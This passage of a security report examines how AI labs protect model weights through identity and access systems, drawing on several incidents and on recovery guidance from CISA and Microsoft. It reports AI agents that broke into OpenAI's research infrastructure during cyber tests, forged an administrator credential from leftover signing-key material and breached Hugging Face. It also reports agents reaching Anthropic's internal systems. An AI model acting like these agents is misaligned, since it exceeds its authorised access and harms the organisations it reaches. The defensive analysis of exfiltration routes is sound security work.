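2. They asked AccessManager, a service that OpenAI built, for a role that could read the storage. GPT-4 suggested specific roles so that people wouldn't ask for broad ones.
3. More than one person approved the request.
4. AccessManager granted the role for a limited time, after which the researcher had to renew it.
5. The researcher opened the storage over a private connection, and Azure checked their login and permissions.

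The research environment could send traffic only to approved internet addresses. OpenAI also restricted who could start the build systems that change its infrastructure, and required several people to approve code before deployment.

This is a sensible design, and two of its measures, approval by several people and permissions that expire, match what RAND recommends for SL3. But OpenAI introduced its list of protections for weights with "may include" and said that research sometimes required exceptions. It also didn't specify several details that would determine how far an intruder in Entra ID could have got.

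| What OpenAI's 2024 description leaves open | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether research had its own tenant | In a shared tenant, a corporate administrator might be able to change who can read weights |
| How approvers logged in to AccessManager | If they used Entra ID, an intruder who controlled it could approve a request as several people |
| Whether an Azure administrator could bypass AccessManager | A Global Administrator can normally grant themselves rights over the tenant's storage |
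| Whether a key outside the administrators' reach encrypted the weights | Without one, anyone who can read the storage has the weights |
| Who held the signing keys for OpenAI's internal login systems | Microsoft signs Entra ID's tokens, but an internal system may sign its own |

If OpenAI still used this design in July 2025, with a tenant on Microsoft's main cloud, the flaw Mollema found could have let an outsider impersonate one of its administrators. Whether the outsider could then have read the weights depends mostly on what the third and fourth rows describe.

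Later information is patchier. Two OpenAI job advertisements, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* and *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, describe one team that builds identity systems to protect model weights, customer data and critical systems across several clouds. This suggests that the same engineers may work on both corporate logins and access to the weights, which would give an attacker one group of people to target. It doesn't mean that a corporate login can give access to the weights, because one team can run several separate identity systems. OpenAI also protects its staff and infrastructure with hardware security keys, according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*.

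In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's research infrastructure during cybersecurity tests. They gained administrator access to part of its cloud, and in a separate run a model used leftover signing-key material to create an administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests. By then, Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

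OpenAI now has AI models search its systems for attack paths, including excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. This is similar to mapping what each credential can access, but a model can also look for software flaws that such a map omits. The other measures in the article include network isolation and access controls, but it doesn't specify whether the model weights have their own identity system.

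Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 describes two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outbound bandwidth. The approval rule raises the same doubt as OpenAI's about how the approvers log in. The bandwidth limit doesn't depend on those logins, so someone who forges both approvals still has to move terabytes through a narrow connection. However, an intruder who can log in as a network administrator may be able to raise the limit, so it also matters who can change it and how they log in.

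### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and most public details come from the Post's article.

The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. Cathedral said they took less than 12 hours to find a way in, but Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* explains that that figure covers only the successful phase. According to Anthropic, the researchers had already spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software directly, without success.

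The two companies disagree about much of the rest. The table draws on Yildirim's *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026) and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of its sales, HR and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records |
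| What they did not reach | Not a focus of its draft report, as published accounts describe it | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code and model weights |
| Conduct | It kept access to data to the absolute minimum | Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity |
| Importance | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

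Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic also briefed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

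Both companies have an interest in how serious the findings look. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has to persuade customers that their data is safe. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, who read the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found significant problems. He also thought that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but that every company struggles with this.

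It isn't clear whether the agents used identity tokens. According to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), nobody has named the vendors or the flaws. The agents could have read salaries inside a vulnerable HR application without any token for Anthropic's other systems. The Slack messages are harder to explain that way, since HR and sales software doesn't usually store them. Perhaps one of the applications held a token for Slack, as Klue's product did for its customers, or perhaps the agents found a password or session. The usual controls for OAuth integrations might have helped if the agents used a stored token. But if they exploited a flaw in an application's own login page, Anthropic could have done little except keep less data in that application or put it behind Anthropic's own network.

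The agents didn't reach the weights, but that is only weak evidence that they couldn't have. A researcher under a testing programme is supposed to stop after demonstrating the flaw, whereas a thief would have searched the Slack messages for passwords and keys. Cutting off access on the same day was fast for business records, where the usual delay is days or weeks, but it could still be too late to protect weights. At one gigabit per second, a thief with access to them could copy 5.4 terabytes in 12 hours.

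According to 凤凰网, an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional business software and argued that private companies shouldn't be developing technology like Anthropic's over Slack. A lab could move its most sensitive discussions to a system inside a separate research environment, but that would be inconvenient, and staff who found it too slow would probably go back to Slack.

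Earlier intrusions at OpenAI also reached communications and accounts. In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where staff discussed the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intruder reportedly took details of OpenAI's product designs but no training data or algorithms. In September 2026, researchers found software flaws that exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Yildirim.

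These cases don't show that weights are beyond attackers' reach. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, who learned of it from the press a year later. A company whose weights were stolen might be even less willing to disclose the theft, and might not know about it.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, a small group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations, reportedly because it is so good at exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays a Bloomberg report, traces the access to a worker at an Anthropic contractor. The worker already had access to some of Anthropic's services and shared the model with colleagues.

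The group found Mythos by guessing its online address, based on how Anthropic had named earlier models. They had learned this from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. Intruders had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used. A map of Anthropic's own permissions wouldn't have shown the connection to Mercor, because the group took only information from the theft, not a login.

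Knowing the address should not have been enough to gain access. The contractor's login appears to have been genuine, so the system probably checked who the contractor was but not whether they were allowed to use this model. Applications that admit users from any Entra ID tenant have a similar flaw.

Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights.

| | Unauthorised use | Stolen weights |
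|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | Answers from a model on the company's servers | A copy of the model |
| Can the company see the requests? | Yes, if it logs them | No |
| Can the company end the access? | Yes, by closing the accounts | No |
| Can the attacker remove the safeguards? | No, though they may find prompts that get around them | Yes, by retraining the model |

Tom's Hardware reports that the breach may have exposed other unreleased models, but describes no theft of weights. The group apparently used Mythos only for simple tasks, such as creating websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. A more hostile group could have used it to find flaws in widely used software and kept the results after losing access. Restricted models therefore need strong login and permission checks even when the weights are well protected. Contractors' accounts should give access only to the models named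 in their contracts, and an account's first use of a model not assigned to it should trigger an alert.

### What outside auditors could verify

Auditors could answer many of the questions companies leave open, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Leading AI companies are to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

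How much the audits reveal about identity will depend on whether the standards cover it. NIST's 2023 controls for identity providers are a better starting point than the SL5 draft standard, which doesn't cover people's logins. For a weights environment, an auditor could test at least these claims:

| The company's claim | How an auditor could test it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate logins can't open the weights environment | List every identity system it accepts, then try to enter with a test account that has corporate administrator rights | Routes through shared laptops or build systems |
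| Two people approve each grant of access | Match the storage system's logs against the approvals, and have an administrator try to reset both approvers' keys | Approvers who don't read what they sign |
| Nobody can copy the signing key | Inspect the hardware module, its backups and the list of people who can use it | Keys that a vendor such as Microsoft holds |
| Access expires on time | Compare current permissions with the end dates on the approvals | Copies that people have already made |
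| Large transfers can't leave | Try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights | A theft spread over months |

The first two tests are the most valuable, and they require the auditor to try the systems instead of only reading policies. A company can have a written rule that two people must approve access and also a forgotten way around it, like the email recovery link in the ten-node example.

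Auditors often check a sample, which works badly for this kind of problem. Suppose a lab has 1,000 permissions connected to its weights environment and two of them bypass the approvers. If the auditor picks 50 at random, the chance of missing both is:

950/1,000 × 949/999 ≈ 90%

A thief needs only one such permission, so the auditor should get all the permission data and compute every route to the weights, using a tool like BloodHound where it covers the lab's systems. The lab may reasonably refuse to let a map of these routes leave its premises, in which case the auditor can do the work on the lab's machines.

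A cloud vendor's own systems are harder to inspect. An auditor at a lab that uses Entra ID can't examine Microsoft's signing keys or find out whether its platform has another flaw like the one from 2025. The auditor can still add a vendor failure to the map and recompute the routes.

An audit's value also depends on the auditor. Tom's Hardware repeats an allegation that LiteLLM, the tool at the start of the Mythos chain, had relied on fake security credentials from a company called Delve. Woodruff found vendors that had security certifications but vulnerable login systems. The AI companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Publishing the list of tests, even without the detailed results, would make it harder for a company to pass an audit in which nobody tried to break into its systems.

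Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. OpenAI withholds how it detects intruders, and knowing even a naming pattern helped the Mythos group. But a lab whose weights environment rejects corporate logins would reveal very little by having its auditor confirm this. A lab that can't yet pass that test has a reason to stay quiet until it fixes the problem, so the standards should set a date by which every company must report its result to the government, if not to the public.

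## Rebuilding trust after an identity system is lost

An AI lab that loses control of its identity system can no longer use that system to tell its own staff from the intruder. The intruder may have sent an email that appears to come from the head of security, or a request for a new administrator account. The people repairing the system need another way to verify each other's identities before they change anything.

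CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, spent months helping victims of the SolarWinds intrusions. Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) warns that once an intruder has administrator credentials or has forged SAML assertions, fixing individual accounts and servers will probably not remove the intruder. The victim should assume that the intruder can reach everything that trusts the identity system, and rebuild that system.

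### The order of recovery

If staff repair something while an intruder still has access, the intruder can steal it or undo the repair, so the order of repairs matters. The order below draws on advice from CISA and Microsoft, and adds in-person checks, which are practical for a lab because it has few administrators.

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up separate communications | An intruder who reads the lab's email would learn every later step |
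| 2. Contain the intrusion | The intruder can't steal more while staff work |
| 3. Prepare clean computers | Malware on an old laptop could capture the new administrators' logins |
| 4. Create new administrators, verified in person | The intruder may control the old accounts and may have edited the staff directory |
| 5. Replace signing keys | With the old key, the intruder could forge a new administrator's login |
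| 6. Remove rogue identity providers and applications | These could give the intruder new tokens after staff revoke the old ones |
| 7. Revoke sessions and refresh tokens | The intruder can no longer use administrator powers to replace them |
| 8. Replace machine secrets, then users' passwords | An intruder with administrator powers could have stolen the new ones |

Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* suggests holding the first conversations by ordinary phone call, outside conference line or encrypted messaging app. The team can then open a new tenant with accounts only for key people, and must never mention the tenant in their normal email.

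Microsoft advises taking the intruder by surprise, and CISA puts a long investigation before the eviction, because an intruder can return through any back door that staff miss. But the intruder can keep stealing while staff investigate. A lab should block outgoing traffic from its weights environment at once, even if that warns the intruder, because it can't get copied weights back. It can look for back doors in the corporate network afterwards.

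After an identity system is lost, somebody has to start a new chain of trust without relying on the old system. A lab could keep a printed list in a safe, with photographs and phone numbers of the people allowed to rebuild its identity system. Two of them would meet, check each other's identity documents, register new security keys on new laptops, and enrol the other administrators in person. *Octo Tempest* (rpeckham, 2024), a Microsoft security blog post about the criminal group of that name, advises creating new administrator accounts and removing the old ones' permissions.

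Replacing a stolen signing key once may not be enough. In AD FS, the previous certificate keeps working after one rotation to give applications time to update, so the lab has to retire that certificate too, which a second rotation does. A lab can't be sure of finding every copy of an old key, such as the leftover material that AI agents used to make an administrator credential at OpenAI in July 2026, so it has to make sure that nothing still accepts the key.

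Octo Tempest adds rogue identity providers to its victims' tenants. Removing the federation with a rogue provider stops the group from creating new tokens but doesn't end sessions it has already started, so responders revoke those afterwards. Staff can also leave a gap during recovery, because when an administrator writes a new login policy, Entra ID automatically exempts that administrator's account. rpeckham advises removing the exemption and exempting only an emergency account.

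Resetting everyone's password is slow, since nobody knows their new password and the help desk's own staff are locked out too. If a lab has 2,000 employees and the help desk spends ten minutes checking each one, the calls take about 333 hours, or just over four working days for a staff of ten. Those days are also a good time for an attacker to phone and pretend to be an employee. rpeckham suggests a video call in which the employee shows a work badge, but a badge is easy to fake on camera. Anyone with access to the weights environment should collect their new login in person.

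### The credentials Cloudflare missed

Machine secrets are easy to overlook, even for a company with a strong security team. After the Okta breach of October 2023, Cloudflare set out to replace thousands of exposed credentials but missed one service token and three service accounts. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff mistakenly believed these were unused.

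The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which holds the company's internal wiki, bug reports and source code. One of the accounts had administrator rights over the bug database, another could read source code, and the last gave access to an isolated cloud environment with no sensitive data. Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a government.

| Date in 2023 (UTC) | What happened |
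|---|---|
| 18 October | The intruder uses the stolen Okta session at Cloudflare |
| 14 November | They start testing the leftover credentials |
| 15 November | They enter the wiki and the bug database |
| 16 November | They create an account that looks like an ordinary employee's |
| 22 November | They install remote-control software on the Atlassian server |
| 23 November, 15:58 | They add a service account to an administrator group, which triggers an alert two minutes later |
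| 23 November, 16:35 | Cloudflare disables the service account |
| 23 November, 17:23 | Cloudflare finds and disables the account the intruder created |
| 24 November, 10:44 | The intruder's last known activity |
| 24 November, 11:59 | Cloudflare removes the remote-control software |

In the eight days before the alert, the intruder had created a second account and installed their own software, so they stayed active for 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the stolen account. They had also read tickets about replacing secrets, bypassing second factors and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, which is good evidence for moving a recovery team's discussions to a separate system.

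Cloudflare's logs showed that the intruder had not got beyond the Atlassian systems, but the company decided not to rely on that. On 27 November it began a second clean-up, which took until 5 January and involved much of its technical staff. They replaced all of the more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in Cloudflare's global network. The intruder had tried and failed to enter a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to the manufacturers and replaced it even though they found nothing.

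CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach* quotes Okta's reply that it had told customers on 19 October to replace their credentials. Cloudflare doesn't dispute that the failure was its own. But replacing thousands of credentials without missing any is harder than it sounds. If a lab has 5,000 and its staff handle each one correctly with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that they miss none is:

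0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%

Staff can best improve those odds by deleting credentials that look unused. This breaks nothing if they are right, and if a program still needs one of the credentials, it stops working and staff learn which program it was. Cloudflare could have deleted all four in October and broken at most a few integrations. A lab could also have its systems reject every credential issued before a certain date, so that any that staff forget stop working automatically.

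### CISA's eviction plan

CISA wrote its 2021 guidance for US agencies where the SolarWinds intruders had gone on to further activity inside the network. It divides the work into three phases and tells agencies to carry out the eviction steps in the order given:

1. Before the eviction, staff work out which systems trust the compromised identity system, look for forged logins and tighten the network.
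2. During the eviction, they disconnect the network from the internet for three to five days. They reset the krbtgt key, rebuild affected machines, replace secrets and separate the cloud from the local network. They secure the cloud administrators before revoking everyone's Microsoft 365 tokens.
3. After the eviction, senior leaders decide when to reconnect. Staff then spend about 60 days tightening administrators' access, and keep watching for the intruder's return.

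CISA has since built a more general tool, announced in July 2025 in *Eviction Strategies Tool Released*. MeriTalk quotes a CISA official, Jermaine Roebuck, as saying that organisations had struggled for years to get the sequence right. A responder enters what the intruder did, and the tool returns a list of countermeasures. According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, the database behind it has more than 100 entries, each listing the preparation needed and the risks. The 2021 plan is still a useful example of how the steps fit together in one large recovery.

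### Why the krbtgt reset takes two steps

If an attacker steals Active Directory's krbtgt key, staff have to change it twice, because domain controllers also accept tickets made with the previous key.

| Stage | Keys that domain controllers accept | Does a ticket forged with the stolen key work? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reset | The stolen key and the one before it | Yes |
| After the first reset | New key 1 and the stolen key | Yes |
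| After the second reset | New key 2 and new key 1 | No |

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a wait of 10 hours between the two resets, because tickets last up to 10 hours by default. By then, users' old tickets have expired, and their computers have new tickets made with the key from the first reset. These tickets still work after the second reset. A company that allows longer-lasting tickets has to wait longer. The wait also gives the first new password time to reach every domain controller.

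Waiting 10 hours between the two password resets lets the intruder keep using forged tickets in the meantime. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, say the wait greatly reduces disruption but may not add any security. CISA's 2021 plan required only that the first reset finish before the second began, whereas its *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) recommends waiting at least 10 hours. The longer wait is reasonable if the lab has disconnected its network, since the intruder can't easily use the forged tickets. If Active Directory is still reachable and gives access to anything irreplaceable, the lab should do the second reset as soon as the first has reached every domain controller, and accept that some applications will fail.

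Even resetting the krbtgt password twice doesn't remove an intruder who can still get into a domain controller and copy the new key. Service tickets the intruder already has also keep working until they expire. Read-only domain controllers and the feature that lets Entra ID issue Kerberos tickets have their own krbtgt accounts, which staff have to reset separately.

### Restoring a forest

If an intruder had full control of Active Directory, the company may have to restore its whole forest, the group of domains that share one directory structure. The main steps are:

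1. Staff shut down every domain controller that can change the directory, so that none can copy the intruder's changes into the restored version.
2. On an isolated network, they restore one domain controller for each domain from a backup, starting with the domain at the root of the forest.
3. They reset the administrators' passwords, the krbtgt password and the passwords that link domains.
4. They remove permissions that the intruder may have added.
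5. They build new domain controllers, check that these copy data to each other correctly, and retire the restored ones.

Choosing which backup to restore is difficult. Microsoft suggests one from a few days before the failure, which suits a fault with a known date. But CISA found that the SolarWinds intruders had often had access for months, so a week-old backup could restore their accounts too. An older backup is safer, but it loses more data and brings back the accounts of people who have since left, which staff have to close again.

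Restoring Active Directory from an old backup can also cause it to reuse account numbers. Active Directory gives each new account a number, and files list the numbers of the accounts that may open them. A restored directory has no record of the numbers it gave out after the backup, so it could give a new contractor the number of a researcher who joined last month. The contractor could then open the researcher's files. Microsoft tells administrators to prevent this by skipping ahead 100,000 numbers.

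A company that restores Active Directory still needs a new domain if the intruder copied the backup key for users' saved secrets. In a reply under rpeckham's post, a Microsoft engineer treats the restored forest as a quick way to regain control before moving to a new one. A lab that has kept Active Directory small could probably skip the restoration and go straight to a new domain.

### Emergency accounts and provider outages

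A lab can also lose its identity provider to an ordinary fault. During an outage at Cloudflare on 12 June 2025, customers couldn't log in to its dashboard through single sign-on, because those logins depended entirely on a service that had failed. Cloudflare notes that its API kept working, so customers who already had credentials for it could still make changes. In another outage, on 18 November 2025, the dashboard mostly worked, but Cloudflare says most users couldn't log in because one component of the login page was down.

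Emergency accounts are meant for use when the identity system is lost. Microsoft recommends at least two, created in Entra ID itself, not connected to any other directory, and secured with a passkey or certificate. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* adds that any use of one should trigger an urgent alert and that staff should test them every quarter. Microsoft now requires a second factor for these accounts, so a lab should use passkeys for all of them, despite the document's advice to exempt at least one from multifactor login.

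Two-person approval can lock a lab out of its own identity system. In Entra ID, a company can require every administrator to get approval before activating their role. If it names no approvers, the active administrators become the approvers, and if no administrator is active, nobody can approve a request. An emergency account with permanent administrator rights avoids this. But whoever holds that account controls the tenant, so the lab should keep the account's security key in a safe and give the PIN to somebody who can't open the safe.

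These accounts are less dependable after a takeover than during an outage. An intruder with the Global Administrator role can delete them, and the lab may then need the vendor's help to get back into its tenant. The lab should agree with the vendor in advance on how to verify the identity of its staff when everyone's email is suspect.

### Rehearsing the recovery

Recovery procedures often depend on the system they are supposed to repair. The phone list may be on a wiki that requires single sign-on, or the backup password may be in a vault that also requires it. After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare found similar problems in its own emergency access and planned to remove such circular dependencies. It finished revising the procedures in 2026, and its engineers now practise using them.

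A lab could rehearse by switching off its identity provider in a test environment and asking the recovery team to rebuild it with only what is in the safe. The team should time each step and record every application that breaks when they replace a key. Microsoft recommends dedicating one domain controller per domain to restoration, so that staff practise on the configuration they will use in a real recovery. CISA's tool can also turn a published intrusion report into a plan for a discussion exercise.

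### Running the weights environment during the rebuild

A lab whose weights environment has its own identity system may be able to keep that environment running while staff rebuild the corporate identity system. CISA allows unaffected systems to stay online if the victim can identify everything the intruder compromised, but warns that this is difficult because an intruder with stolen credentials looks like an ordinary user. The lab should therefore check the weights environment's logs for signs of intrusion before relying on the separation.

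Until the rebuild is finished, it should also accept nothing from the corporate side, including new accounts, replacement security keys and new code. The environment should go back to programs that the lab approved before the intrusion began. At Cloudflare, the intruder could read source code a day before the alert, and an intruder who can also change code could hide malicious changes in a release that staff approve in good faith. Approvers can confirm urgent requests with each other by phone or in person. Under these limits, customers could keep using existing models, but research that needs new code would stop.

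If both sides share an identity system, the lab should shut down all access to the weights, including the servers that handle customer requests. Five days offline would be expensive, but leaving the weights reachable for that long would give the intruder plenty of time to copy them.

### What recovery can't undo

Rebuilding an identity system can't retrieve weights that an intruder has already copied, and a lab may never know for certain whether any were copied. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the intruder had taken the 76 code repositories they had packed up for download, so it treated all of them as stolen. Prince and colleagues say that engineers then searched the code for secrets and flaws that an attacker could use, and replaced the secrets. This made the code much less useful to a thief. A lab can't do the same with weights, because the model itself is the valuable part and a stolen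 copy works just as well. It can only warn the government and others who may be at risk, and prepare for somebody to use the model without its safeguards.

If the intruder copied encrypted weights but never obtained the decryption key, the lab can limit the damage by encrypting its own copy with a new key and destroying every copy of the old key. The stolen files then stay unreadable even if the intruder breaks in again. This works only if the old key was stored where no login from the lost identity system could reach it.
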